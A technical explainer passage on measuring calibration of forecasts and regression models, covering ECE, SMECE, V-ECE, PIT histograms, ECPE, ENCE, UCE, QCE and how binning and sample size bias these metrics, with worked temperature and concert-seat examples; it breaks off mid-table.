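A tolerance is less arbitrary when it comes from a decision someone has to make. A passenger who can wait ten minutes for a connection wants to know the probability that the predicted arrival time is within ten minutes of the actual one. That is a yes-or-no event, and ECE is a reasonable measure of how well a forecaster predicts it. When no single tolerance is natural, an evaluator can report several. *Do Math Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?* (2025) reports the share of predictions within tolerances such as 5, 10, 30, 60 and 120 minutes, along with a version that gives partial credit for near misses. These figures measure accuracy, not calibration,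 but they show how much the tolerance matters.

### One nominal level leaves one bin

ECE can be applied to prediction intervals because an outcome either falls inside its interval or does not, and the nominal level is the stated probability that it falls inside. The evaluator can use the nominal level as the confidence and count each outcome inside its interval as a correct answer.

However, forecasters usually issue all their intervals at the same level. If every interval is a 90% interval, all the cases land in one bin and the formula reduces to

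$$\text{ECE} = |\,\text{PICP} - 0.9\,|.$$

This is the absolute coverage error under a new name, so it adds no information.

If the nominal level varies between cases, ECE works as it does for a classifier. For example, a forecaster might issue 50 intervals at 60%, of which 25 hit, and 50 intervals at 90%, of which 45 hit. The ECE is then 0.05, as in the first table, and the bins show that the error comes from the 60% intervals.

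An evaluator with intervals at a single level cannot bin cases by level and has to form the bins another way. Some measures use intervals at many levels for every case and average the coverage errors, or sort the cases by how uncertain the forecaster was. Others apply classifier tools to the hits and misses to see whether hits are more likely for some kinds of case.

Even with a proper set of bins, uninformative forecasts can have a low ECE, whether they are class probabilities or intervals. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) gives the example of a problem in which 60% of the cases belong to one category. A classifier that always assigns that category a probability of 60%, the equivalent of a climatological forecast, has an ECE of zero, although it does not distinguish between individual cases.

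### Outcomes between 0 and 1

ECE is easiest to misapply when the outcome is itself between 0 and 1, such as the share of seats sold for a concert. A prediction of 0.6 looks like a probability, so an evaluator can put it straight into the formula. The evaluator groups cases with similar predictions into bins and compares the average prediction with the average outcome in each bin. The calculation runs without an error message and gives a number between 0 and 1.

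ECE can reveal bias. If concerts predicted to sell 60% of their seats sell 50% on average, the gap for that bin is 0.1. However, ECE does not measure how far individual outcomes fall from the prediction. Suppose every concert at two theatres is predicted to sell 50% of its seats. At the first theatre, half of the concerts sell 49% and half sell 51%. At the second, half sell 10% and half sell 90%. Both theatres average 50%, so the ECE is zero for each. An interval from 45% to 55% would contain every outcome at the first theatre and none at the second.

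Comparing the average forecast with the average outcome is enough for yes-or-no events because the average determines their whole distribution. If an event happens 60% of the time, the outcomes are 1 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest. Continuous outcomes with an average of 0.6 can be tightly clustered or widely scattered, so a forecast of the average leaves out the spread, which a prediction interval is supposed to describe.

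### Labels that are probabilities

Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, argues that ECE is a measure for binary labels (0 or 1) and that using it with any other kind of label is a category error. He is concerned with labels that are probabilities, such as a radiologist's estimate that a scan has a 70% chance of showing a malignant tumour, or the probabilities that a small model learns to copy from a larger one. In such cases, the evaluator may want to know whether a model's probability matches the probability in the label.

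SMECE uses the ECE formula but replaces the share of positive cases in each bin with the average probability label. If the model predicts 0.6 for three scans that the radiologist rated at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the gap between the prediction and the average label is zero. If all the labels are 0 or 1, SMECE equals ECE. A model that reproduces every label exactly has a SMECE of zero for any number of cases, whereas sampling error usually keeps its ECE above zero.

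Leznik's main experiment is weaker evidence against ECE than it first appears, because of how he assigned the labels. He simulated a model that gives the exact probability of the positive category for every input, and its ECE stayed at 0.1151 with 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 cases. But he labelled each case 1 if its probability was at least 50% and 0 otherwise. Every case with a predicted probability of 70% was therefore positive, so the model was underconfident about these labels and the ECE correctly reflected that. If the evaluator instead draws each label at random with the predicted probability, as in a real biopsy, the ECE approaches zero as cases accumulate, which Leznik acknowledges.

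He also argues that ECE gives a better score to a model that predicts 0.99 than to one that predicts 0.51 when the true probability is 0.51. That would be true only if the evaluator compared each prediction with its own outcome. ECE averages the outcomes in a bin first, so with plenty of data the model that predicts 0.51 has an ECE of about zero and the model that predicts 0.99 has an ECE of about 0.48.

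SMECE solves the problem of probability labels, provided that the labels are what the model should match. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, instead treat human judgments as error-prone reports of a true yes-or-no answer, and correct each label for the annotator's error rates. Suppose an annotator flags 80% of malignant scans and 10% of harmless ones. If the annotator flags 45% of the scans in a bin, the corrected share of malignant scans is (0.45 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 50%. The two approaches would give different calibration results for the same model, and the choice between them depends on whether annotators disagree because of real uncertainty or because of mistakes.

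Neither approach makes ECE suitable for continuous outcomes. For the share of seats sold, SMECE is the same calculation as in the theatre example and would be zero for both theatres. It can also be zero when the labels are probabilities and the predictions are unrelated to them. If one scan has a label of 0.1 and another 0.9, a model that predicts 0.5 for both has a SMECE of zero.

### Estimation problems that classifiers also have

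Even for categorical outcomes, as is well known, ECE can give inaccurate estimates of calibration error when the number of cases is limited. A better estimator can reduce this problem, but the difficulties with continuous outcomes would remain even with unlimited data.

Suppose half of the cases in a test are positive and half are negative. A classifier that assigns every case a 50% probability of being positive has an ECE of zero. If it instead assigns 51% to each positive case and 49% to each negative one, its true calibration error jumps from 0 to 0.49, because all the cases rated 51% are positive and none of those rated 49% are. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) lists this discontinuity and the difficulty of estimating ECE among the measure's main problems.

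The choice of bins determines whether the evaluator notices the jump. With ten equal bins, predictions of 49% and 51% fall into different bins and the estimated ECE is 0.49. With 15 equal bins, both fall into the middle bin, where the average prediction and the share of positive cases are both 50%, so the errors cancel and the estimated ECE is zero.

Real classifiers are rarely this extreme, but the number of bins can matter for them too. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* reports that more bins revealed higher calibration errors in image classifiers, and that methods for adjusting a model's probabilities worked less well than earlier papers had found. By contrast, *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), a study of models that label every pixel in an image, found that moving from 20 to 50 bins changed ECE only slightly for most methods and left their ranking the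 same. One likely reason is that images contain so many pixels that even narrow bins hold plenty of cases.

With few cases, ECE tends to be too high for a well-calibrated model because chance alone produces a positive gap in every bin, as it does with the absolute coverage error. If a perfectly calibrated model predicts a yes-or-no event with probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, its expected ECE is about 0.07 with 200 cases and ten bins. It rises to about 0.10 with the same 200 cases in 20 bins, and falls to about 0.02 with 2,000 cases in ten bins. Comparing two models by ECE on test sets of different sizes could therefore easily lead to choosing the wrong one.

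Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias in simulations modelled on real image classifiers. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models, and the best number of bins grew with the number of cases. They proposed using the largest number of bins for which accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. For three of ten trained networks, the best method of adjusting the probabilities was different under this version than under the usual version with 15 bins.

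### What the 2026 estimators repair

Two methods from 2026 do without bins. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, start by setting some of the cases aside. On the rest, they train a second model to correct the classifier's probabilities. They then use this second model only to decide whether each probability in the held-out cases should be higher or lower. For a yes-or-no event with outcome $y_i$ (1 or 0) and stated probability $p_i$, the estimate is

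$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(y_i - p_i),$$

where $s_i$ is +1 if the second model would raise the probability, −1 if it would lower it and 0 if it would leave it alone. Suppose a classifier states 0.9 for an event that really happens 80% of the time, and the second model correctly suggests a lower value. Each case in which the event happens contributes −0.1 and each case in which it doesn't contributes +0.9. The average is 0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.10, which is the true gap. If the second model suggests the wrong direction, the contribution is −0.10. If the classifier was calibrated to begin with, the average is zero whichever direction the second model suggests. The estimate is therefore never too high on average.

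Berta and colleagues tested this on 176 two-category classifiers, using artificial labels drawn from known probabilities so that they knew the true error. Most estimators that fit their corrections to the same cases they evaluate, as binned ECE does, overestimated it in 69% to 98% of runs. Versions of V-ECE overestimated it in 13% to 34%, and the median V-ECE estimate was 84% of the true value. With two categories, a binned ECE with equal numbers of cases in each bin was about as accurate as V-ECE. V-ECE's advantage was much larger with three or more categories. It can also measure overconfidence and underconfidence separately, which ordinary ECE cannot.

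Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, take a simpler route. They sort the cases by stated probability, so that neighbours in the list have nearly the same one. They then multiply each case's error by its neighbour's and average the products:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(y_{i} - p_{i})(y_{i+1} - p_{i+1}).$$

If the classifier is calibrated, the errors of neighbouring cases are independent and average zero, so their products also average zero. If it states 0.9 for events that happen 80% of the time, each error averages −0.1 and the products average 0.01, the square of the gap. The evaluator has no bins or other settings to choose. On average the result never exceeds the true squared error, and for four or more cases it averages zero only if the classifier is perfectly calibrated. Binned ECE lacks this last property, as the example with 49% and 51%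 shows.

Chatterjee and Barber adapt a proof that, when predictions can take any value around 0.5, every estimator of calibration error has some data distribution for which its average estimate is off by at least 0.125 on the squared scale, however many cases there are. When every stated probability is different, the evaluator sees only one outcome for each and has to assume that cases with similar probabilities behave alike. The ranking method is accurate when the gap between stated and true probabilities changes smoothly, which is a mild assumption for most classifiers.

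Both methods take yes-or-no outcomes or categories as input, so they inherit all the difficulties with continuous outcomes:

- If only exact matches count as right, every label is 0. The new estimators would confirm, more precisely than before, that the error is as large as the stated confidence.
- With a tolerance, they would give a better estimate of the error at that tolerance, but the evaluator would still have to choose it.
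- If all intervals have the same nominal level, the second model in V-ECE can only suggest raising or lowering that one level. The result is an estimate of the absolute coverage error, which the evaluator could have found by counting hits.
- For the two theatres, the errors around the average prediction are independent from one concert to the next. Their products average zero whether the errors are 0.01 or 0.4, so the ranking method would not detect the difference in spread either.

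### Other measures with the same name

Wibbeke and colleagues conclude that standard ECE is specific to classification and describe several measures that researchers have adapted from it. Many papers on continuous outcomes still report an "ECE", but they calculate it in several different ways. The 2026 paper with ten slices applies the classifier formula to categories that the evaluator made up. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023), a tutorial, uses the name for the average gap between measured and nominal coverage over a set of levels, which is 0.043 in its example with 11 levels. According to the tutorial, the paper usually credited with extending ECE to continuous outcomes derived calibration curves but never defined an ECE for them.

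*Assessing the Probabilistic Fit of Neural Regressors via Conditional Congruence* (2024) examines another version of ECE, which measures how far the PIT values are from an even spread. A PIT value is the probability the forecast gave to values at or below the outcome. This version works for continuous outcomes but fails for counts, such as the number of storms in a month. If a forecaster correctly gives a 50% chance of no storms and a 50% chance of one, every PIT value is either 0.5 or 1, so the values can't spread evenly even though the forecast is perfect. In the paper's tests, this ECE was close to zero for a calibrated model of a continuous outcome but overstated the error of models designed for counts.

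## Calibration errors devised for continuous outcomes

Calibration measures for continuous outcomes extend a single coverage error in one of two ways. Some compare measured and nominal coverage at many levels for the same cases, like the "ECE" with 11 levels in the engineering tutorial. Others group the cases by the forecaster's stated standard deviation and check each group separately. A single interval per case is not enough for any of these measures, which need a full predictive distribution or at least a forecast value with a standard deviation.

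### The PIT histogram

Over many days, a calibrated forecaster's PIT values (each the forecast probability of a value at or below the outcome) spread evenly between 0 and 1, so each bar of a ten-bar histogram contains about 10% of the days.

The shape of the histogram gives a clue to what is wrong. These are the bars that four versions of the temperature forecaster would produce with unlimited data:

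| Forecaster | PIT 0 to 0.1 | PIT 0.4 to 0.5 | PIT 0.9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| States a standard deviation of 0.8 instead of 1 | 15.3% | 8.0% | 15.3% |
| States a standard deviation of 1.25 instead of 1 | 5.5% | 12.4% | 5.5% |
| Always half a degree too high | 21.7% | 9.4% | 3.7% |

Distributions that are too narrow produce a U-shaped histogram, because too many outcomes land in the tails. Distributions that are too wide produce a hump in the middle, and a constant bias produces a slope. Coverage error at a single level doesn't distinguish these cases as clearly. However, comparing many models requires a numerical summary of the histogram.

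### Averaging the gaps over many levels

The best-known number comes from Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*. The evaluator picks $m$ levels $p_1, \dots, p_m$, such as 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. For each level, the evaluator finds $\hat p_j$, the share of cases with a PIT value of at most $p_j$. This is the share of outcomes at or below the forecaster's $p_j$-quantile, and for a calibrated forecaster it should be close to $p_j$. A plot of $\hat p_j$ against $p_j$, called a calibration curve, then follows the diagonal. The calibration error adds up the squared gaps:

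$$\text{cal} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j\,(p_j - \hat p_j)^2.$$

The weights $w_j$ let an evaluator give less importance to levels with little data, but Kuleshov and colleagues set them all to 1 in their experiments.

For the forecaster who states a standard deviation of 0.8, 15.3% of outcomes fall below the 10% quantile, 25.0% below the 20% quantile and 33.7% below the 30% quantile. With nine levels from 10% to 90%, the squared gaps add up to 0.014. With 99 levels from 1% to 99%, they add up to about 0.15, although the forecasts are the same. Readers therefore can't compare results from papers that use different numbers of levels. Wibbeke and colleagues describe a version that avoids this by taking the square root of the average squared gap, which gives about 0.04 in both cases.

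Cui, Hu and Zhu (2020), in *Calibrated Reliable Regression using Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, replaced the squares with absolute values. Gaps between probabilities are small numbers and their squares are smaller still, so absolute gaps make it easier to tell models apart. Their expectation of coverage probability error (ECPE) is the average absolute coverage error of prediction intervals over $m$ nominal levels:

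$$\text{ECPE} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left|\,\lambda_j - \text{PICP}(\lambda_j)\,\right|.$$

The forecaster with a standard deviation of 0.8 has an ECPE of 0.076 over the central intervals from 10% to 90%, so measured coverage differs from the nominal level by 7.6 percentage points on average. Cui and colleagues also report the largest gap, the same quantity that the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses. For this forecaster, it is 10.7 points, at the 70% level.

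One of their datasets contains hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. A neural network that measured its uncertainty by randomly switching off some of its units had an ECPE of 0.258, an ensemble of networks had 0.038, and the method Cui and colleagues proposed had 0.006. Differences this large are easy to trust, but small ones need more care because chance alone gives a perfect forecaster an ECPE of about 0.034 with 100 independent cases and 0.011 with 1,000.

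An evaluator can also use every level at once and measure the area between the calibration curve and the diagonal:

$$\int_0^1 \left|\,\text{PICP}(\lambda) - \lambda\,\right| d\lambda.$$

This area is 0.070 for the forecaster in the example and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the intervals never contain the outcome. *Uncertainty-Aware Body Composition Analysis with Deep Regression Ensembles on UK Biobank MRI* (2021) credits the measure to Gustafsson and colleagues and applies it to neural networks that estimate body measurements from scans. The networks understated their uncertainty. Multiplying the predicted uncertainty by a fixed factor for each body measurement greatly reduced the area on the validation data, and the same factors also helped on new test data.

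### Two errors that can go unnoticed

None of these measures penalises a climatological forecaster, who issues the same historical distribution every day. If the climate is stable, this forecast has a flat PIT histogram, and its calibration error and ECPE are both zero. Kuleshov and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend also reporting sharpness, which they measure as the average variance of the predictive distributions.

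The other error affects ECPE but not Kuleshov's measure. Suppose 10% of outcomes lie above a forecaster's central 90% intervals and none lie below. Coverage is exactly 90%, so the coverage error at that level is zero. The problem is visible at the one-sided levels, where no outcomes fall below the 5% quantile instead of 5%, and only 90% fall below the 95% quantile.

A forecaster can produce almost exactly this pattern by being too low and too cautious at once. Suppose the temperature forecasts are always 1.11 degrees too low and the stated standard deviation is 1.45 instead of 1. The 90% intervals contain 89.9% of outcomes. But only 13% of outcomes fall below the forecaster's median, which should have half of them below it. With unlimited data and nine levels from 10% to 90%, the two measures rank the forecasters differently:

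| Forecaster | Kuleshov's error | ECPE |
|---|---|---|
| Same historical distribution every day | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation stated as 0.8 | 0.014 | 0.076 |
| 1.11 degrees too low, standard deviation stated as 1.45 | 0.69 | 0.045 |

The forecaster who is more than a degree off gets a better ECPE than the one who slightly understates the spread. One-sided levels are therefore safer when a full predictive distribution is available. If every quantile is right, every central interval is right too, but the reverse doesn't hold.

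### When the cases share an unknown

A PIT histogram can also be uneven for a reason that some statisticians wouldn't count as a fault. Gopal (2021), in *Why Calibration Error is Wrong Given Model Uncertainty*, considers models that include uncertainty about their own parameters. To illustrate with temperatures, suppose a new thermometer has a fixed but unknown offset, which the forecaster believes is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Daily scatter also has a standard deviation of 1. Before anyone has used the thermometer, the correct distribution for any single reading has a variance of 2.

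But the thermometer has only one offset. If that offset is 0.5 degrees, 31% of readings will fall below the forecaster's median instead of 50%, however many readings the evaluator collects. Gopal concludes that calibration error would lead people to distrust a correct model. He proposes drawing one set of parameters from the model, simulating a whole dataset from it, and repeating this many times. The evaluator then checks whether the real calibration error is unusual compared with the simulated ones.

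This is a good argument against rejecting the model, but a weaker one for relying on its intervals. Someone who receives a year of these forecasts will see the intervals miss much more often on one side than on the other. A forecaster who kept issuing them would also be ignoring the information about the offset in the first few weeks of readings.

### Levi and colleagues' case against averaging over all cases

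Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019) argue in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* that Kuleshov's definition of calibration can't tell informative uncertainty estimates from random noise, because it averages over the whole dataset.

Kuleshov and colleagues proposed a method for correcting forecasts. If only 80 of 100 outcomes fall below a model's 95% quantiles, the method relabels those values as 80% quantiles. It does this at every level by using isotonic regression to fit a curve that never falls. In their tests on eight public datasets, the method lowered a neural network's calibration error every time, in one case from 0.205 to 0.017. However, the share of PIT values below $p$ can never fall as $p$ rises, so such a curve always fits it perfectly. The method can therefore calibrate any forecaster up to sampling error, even one whose stated uncertainty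 is unrelated to the real uncertainty.

Levi and colleagues give an example in which the forecasts need no correction. The outcome $y$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For each case, the forecaster draws a number $z$ from the same distribution, independently of the case, and issues a Cauchy distribution centred on 0 with width $|z|$. (A Cauchy distribution is bell-shaped, with tails so heavy that it has no variance.) The PIT value depends only on the ratio $y/|z|$, which follows a standard Cauchy distribution because $y$ and $z$ are independent standard normal variables. The PIT values are therefore exactly uniform.

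The 90% interval of a Cauchy distribution with width $|z|$ extends $6.31\,|z|$ to either side. When $z$ is 0.1, the interval is plus or minus 0.63 and contains the outcome 47% of the time. When $z$ is 2, the interval is plus or minus 12.6 and almost always contains the outcome. Over all cases, coverage is exactly 90%, and it also matches the nominal level for every other interval, even though the widths are random.

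In an experiment with 50,000 artificial cases, the outcomes had standard deviations between 0.1 and 1, but the model's predicted standard deviations were random numbers between 1 and 10. After Kuleshov's correction, measured and nominal probabilities matched almost perfectly at every level. The result was nearly the same when the model learned the real standard deviations, so comparing these probabilities couldn't distinguish a useful model from a useless one.

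Reporting sharpness alongside the calibration error solves only part of this problem. The average stated variance doesn't change if someone shuffles the variances among the cases, so it can't show whether the wide distributions belong to the uncertain cases.

### Expected normalized calibration error

Levi and colleagues propose a different definition. Among all cases with a stated variance of $\sigma^2$, the average squared error of the forecasts should be $\sigma^2$. Since most models state a slightly different variance for every case, an evaluator has to group similar ones. The expected normalized calibration error (ENCE) does so in four steps:

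1. Sort the cases by their stated standard deviation and split them into $B$ bins with equal numbers of cases.
2. In each bin, average the stated variances and take the square root. The result is the root mean variance (RMV).
3. In the same bin, average the squared differences between forecast and outcome and take the square root. The result is the root mean squared error (RMSE).
4. Divide the gap between the two by the RMV, and average over the bins:

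$$\text{ENCE} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{|\text{RMV}_b - \text{RMSE}_b|}{\text{RMV}_b}.$$

Suppose a forecaster states a standard deviation of 1 degree on 50 calm days and 2 degrees on 50 unsettled days, and the RMSE is 1.2 degrees on the calm days and 1.8 on the unsettled ones. The RMSE differs from the stated standard deviation by 20% and 10%, so with one bin for each group the ENCE is the average, 0.15. Random uncertainty estimates, as in Levi's experiment, give a high ENCE because the errors are about the same size in every bin while the stated standard deviations differ.

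ENCE doesn't solve the problem of the climatological forecaster, who states the same standard deviation every day. This matches the overall size of the errors, so the ENCE is zero. Levi and colleagues recognise this and suggest also reporting how much the stated standard deviations vary, as a fraction of their average. But this second number has no correct value. In the running example the errors have the same spread every day, so the correct forecaster's standard deviations don't vary. The forecaster with random widths would score well on it.

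Their test on real images also shows that the objection is stronger against Kuleshov's definition than against the correction method. They used a detector that draws boxes around cars and people in road scenes and gives a standard deviation for each box's position and size. Multiplying all the standard deviations by one factor lowered the ENCE for horizontal position from 16.5% to 8.3%, and Kuleshov's method lowered it to 6.0%. For box width, the single factor lowered the ENCE from 24.4% to 8.4%, and Kuleshov's method lowered it to 12.6%. Either method improves the stated uncertainties when they are already informative.

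### Variances and coverage within bins

Two related measures use the same idea with a different comparison inside each bin. Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging*, use the uncertainty calibration error (UCE). The evaluator divides the range of stated variances into bins of equal width, compares the mean squared error (MSE) with the mean variance (MV) in each, and weights the gaps by the number of cases $N_b$:

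$$\text{UCE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{N_b}{N}\,|\text{MSE}_b - \text{MV}_b|.$$

In the example with calm and unsettled days, the gaps are |1.44 − 1| = 0.44 and |3.24 − 4| = 0.76, so the UCE is 0.60 square degrees Celsius. In Fahrenheit, the same forecasts have a UCE of 1.94, but their ENCE is still 0.15. Laves and colleagues rescaled all their outcomes, such as patients' ages and the positions of surgical instruments, to lie between 0 and 1, which makes UCE values easier to compare. Even then, bins with a large variance can dominate the total. A standard deviation that is 10% too small adds a hundred times as much to the UCE in a bin where the standard deviation is 10 as in an equally large bin where it is 1. Wibbeke and colleagues note that the squared errors make UCE more sensitive to outliers.

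The quantile calibration error (QCE) compares coverage instead of variances. Küppers, Schneider and Haselhoff (2022), in *Parametric and Multivariate Uncertainty Calibration for Regression and Object Detection*, group the cases by stated standard deviation and calculate each case's squared error divided by its stated variance. If the errors are normal and the variances are right, this ratio follows a chi-squared distribution, and it stays below 2.71 in 90% of cases. In each bin, $\text{freq}_b$ is the share of cases that stay below the cut-off for the chosen level $\tau$:

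$$\text{QCE}(\tau) = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{N_b}{N}\,|\text{freq}_b - \tau|.$$

For a single quantity, the squared error divided by the stated variance is below 2.71 exactly when the outcome falls within 1.645 stated standard deviations of the forecast, so $\text{freq}_b$ is the coverage of the central 90% intervals in that bin. With normal errors, coverage in the example is 83.0% on the calm days and 93.2% on the unsettled days, which gives a QCE of about 0.051 at the 90% level. Coverage over all 100 days is 88.1%, an error of only 0.019, because the low coverage on calm days and the high coverage on unsettled days partly cancel out.

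QCE also works for several quantities at once, such as the two coordinates, width and height of a box around a car. It then uses a squared distance that accounts for the stated correlations between the quantities, with a cut-off of 7.78 for four quantities at the 90% level. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) defines a version without bins, the marginal QCE. For a single quantity, the marginal QCE is the absolute coverage error, and its average over several levels is the ECPE.

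### Right variance, wrong intervals

The choice between comparing variances and comparing coverage matters when errors aren't normal. Küppers and colleagues tested several ways of correcting object detectors. One detector, run on a large set of everyday photographs, gave these results, with QCE averaged over levels from 5% to 95%:

| Correction | QCE | ENCE | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.115 | 0.530 | 553 |
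| Isotonic regression (Kuleshov's method) | 0.029 | 0.113 | 105 |
| One factor for all standard deviations | 0.167 | 0.072 | 84 |

Multiplying by one factor gave the better ENCE and UCE but made the QCE worse than no correction, probably because the detectors' errors had heavier tails than a normal distribution. A few very large errors raise the variance, and a normal distribution with that variance is too wide for most cases.

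A forecast can have an ENCE of zero and still have the wrong coverage. Suppose the errors follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavy tails, and the forecaster states the right standard deviation in every case. With unlimited data, the ENCE is zero. But if the forecaster uses the normal formula for the intervals, the 50% intervals contain 67% of outcomes and the 90% intervals contain 93.5%. ENCE and UCE suit applications that need a variance, such as software that tracks a moving object. For users of the intervals, an ENCE near zero is not enough to show that coverage is right. Neither measure is defined for forecasts that have no variance, such as Cauchy distributions.

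Bias causes a similar problem. The forecaster who is always 1.11 degrees too low has an RMSE of 1.49 and states a standard deviation of 1.45, so the ENCE is only 0.03. Walker, Reith-Braun and Hanebeck give the general condition in *Weaknesses of the ANEES and New Calibration Measures for Multivariate Predictions*. If a forecast is off by $\Delta$ and the true variance is $\sigma^2$, overstating the variance by a factor of $1 + \Delta^2/\sigma^2$ makes it match the mean squared error exactly.

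In their simulation of 10,000 outcomes with 40 cases per bin, QCE could not detect the bias. They report that UCE and ENCE did somewhat better and attribute this to the bins. That is doubtful for ENCE, because all the forecasts have the same stated variance, so the bins are arbitrary groups that differ only by chance. At this bin size, ENCE should average about 0.089 for the perfect forecaster and about 0.077 for one who is a full degree off with a variance twice as large as it should be, which gives the biased forecaster the better score. An evaluator who uses any of these binned measures should also check the average error or the one-sided levels.

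### A perfect forecaster's ENCE is not zero

The 0.089 in that calculation shows that ENCE, like ECE, has a weakness in finite samples, where chance alone produces a positive gap in every bin.

The size of this effect is easy to work out for normal errors. With $N$ cases in $B$ equal bins, each bin has $N/B$ cases, and the relative standard error of its RMSE is about $\sqrt{B/(2N)}$. The average absolute size of a normal error is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation. Multiplying the two gives the expected ENCE of a perfect forecaster:

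$$\text{ENCE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{B}{\pi N}}.$$

With 1,000 cases, a perfect forecaster has an expected ENCE of 0.056 with 10 bins and 0.126 with 50. A forecaster who states standard deviations that are 10% too small would have an ENCE of 0.11 with unlimited data. An evaluator who scored the perfect forecaster on 1,000 cases with 50 bins, and the other on a much larger dataset, would rank them the wrong way round. QCE has the same weakness. At the 90% level, a perfect forecaster with 1,000 cases has an expected QCE of about 0.024 with 10 bins and 0.051 with 50.

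Pernot (2023), in *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics*, demonstrated this dependence in simulations with 5,000 cases. For a calibrated forecaster, ENCE grew in proportion to the square root of the number of bins and reached about 5% with 36 bins, as the formula predicts. When he made the stated standard deviation wrong by 5% to 25%, ENCE stayed near the true relative error with few bins, then rose as bins were added. The larger the error, the more bins it took before ENCE began to rise. The number of bins therefore has little effect on ENCE for a badly calibrated model but can determine its value for a well-calibrated one. This is a problem because researchers often use ENCE to show how well a model performs after correction.

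Many published studies use 10 to 15 bins, and some use far more. Pernot concludes that comparisons are valid only with identical binning. The formula implies that the number of cases must also be the same.

### Extrapolating to zero bins

Pernot's remedy is to calculate ENCE for several numbers of bins, $B$, plot the results against $\sqrt{B}$ and fit a straight line. The intercept estimates the calibration error without the part due to chance. If its 95% confidence interval includes zero, the data are compatible with perfect calibration. He recommends at least 30 cases per bin, and leaving out the results for the smallest numbers of bins if they don't follow the line.

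He also proposes an alternative, the Z-variance error (ZVE). It divides each error by its stated standard deviation and calculates the variance $v_b$ of these ratios in each bin, which should be 1:

$$\text{ZVE} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}|\ln v_b|\right).$$

A perfect ZVE is 1. It also rises with the number of bins and needs the same extrapolation, but a few extreme errors affect it less. Pernot applied both measures to three published datasets from chemistry and materials science, after the original researchers had corrected the uncertainties. The last column is the slope that the formula for a perfect forecaster with normal errors gives, $1/\sqrt{\pi N}$:

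| Dataset | Cases | ENCE intercept | ZVE intercept | ENCE slope | Slope for normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular energies | 13,885 | 0.019 | 1.027 | 0.0064 | 0.0048 |
| Diffusion | 2,040 | 0.06 | 1.11 | 0.013 | 0.0125 |
| Perovskites (a type of crystal) | 3,836 | 0.071 | 1.11 | 0.0149 | 0.0091 |

All the intercepts differ significantly from their ideal values, so none of the models was perfectly calibrated. The original study of molecular energies reported an ENCE of about 5% with 15 bins. According to the fitted line, roughly half of that came from chance variation within bins, and the real error was about 2%.

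The slopes also show why an evaluator can't just subtract $\sqrt{B/(\pi N)}$ from a measured ENCE. The slope for the diffusion data is close to the formula's, but the slope for the perovskites is more than 60% steeper. The constant depends on the distribution of the errors, and heavy tails make it larger.

Every point on the line comes from the same cases, so the points aren't independent, and the usual confidence interval for the intercept is likely to be too narrow. An evaluator with full predictive distributions can simulate instead, much as Gopal does for calibration error. The evaluator draws artificial outcomes from the forecaster's distributions, calculates ENCE with the same bins each time, and checks whether the real ENCE is higher than nearly all the simulated ones.

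### Ties in the stated uncertainty

Correcting a model with isotonic regression also complicates binning. The fitted curve rises in steps, so many cases get exactly the same standard deviation. Pernot (2023), in *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression*, found only 138 different values among the 13,885 molecular energies, and the largest group of ties contained about 1,500 cases. When a bin boundary falls inside such a group, the order of the data file determines which cases go into which bin.

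As a worst case, he sorted the tied cases by the size of their errors. This raised the ENCE from 0.063 to 0.33 with 50 bins and from 0.05 to 0.13 with 15 bins, though the forecasts and outcomes were the same. Random reordering changed the ENCE by only about 0.004, but that could still change the test results. In the original order, the tests based on the extrapolated ENCE and ZVE both rejected perfect calibration. Among 250 random orders, about 8% passed the ENCE test and 34% passed the ZVE test.

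Pernot suggests that researchers report how much shuffling the ties changes their results. He also recommends centred isotonic regression, a variant that avoids the steps and therefore the ties.

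## How coverage measures treat intervals that are too wide or too narrow

Measured coverage changes a lot when intervals are too narrow and only a little when they are too wide. In the running example, the correct 90% interval is 3.29 degrees wide. If the forecaster multiplies that width by the same factor every day, coverage over many days is:

| Width factor | Width in degrees | Coverage | Coverage error (points) |
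|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.64 | 58.9% | −31.1 |
| 0.8 | 2.63 | 81.2% | −8.8 |
| 1 | 3.29 | 90.0% | 0 |
| 1.25 | 4.11 | 96.0% | +6.0 |
| 2 | 6.58 | 99.9% | +9.9 |

Halving the interval width lowers coverage by 31 percentage points, while doubling it raises coverage by only 10. Both widths are wrong by a factor of two, but the absolute coverage error is about three times as large for the narrow intervals.

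### The ceiling on over-coverage

Coverage can't exceed 100%, so a positive coverage error can never be larger than 100% minus the nominal level. The ceiling is 10 points for a 90% interval, 5 for a 95% interval and 1 for a 99% interval. With normal errors, the same width factors give these coverage errors in percentage points:

| Nominal level | Half width | 0.8 of the width | 1.25 times the width | Double width |
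|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −23.6 | −8.9 | +10.1 | +32.3 |
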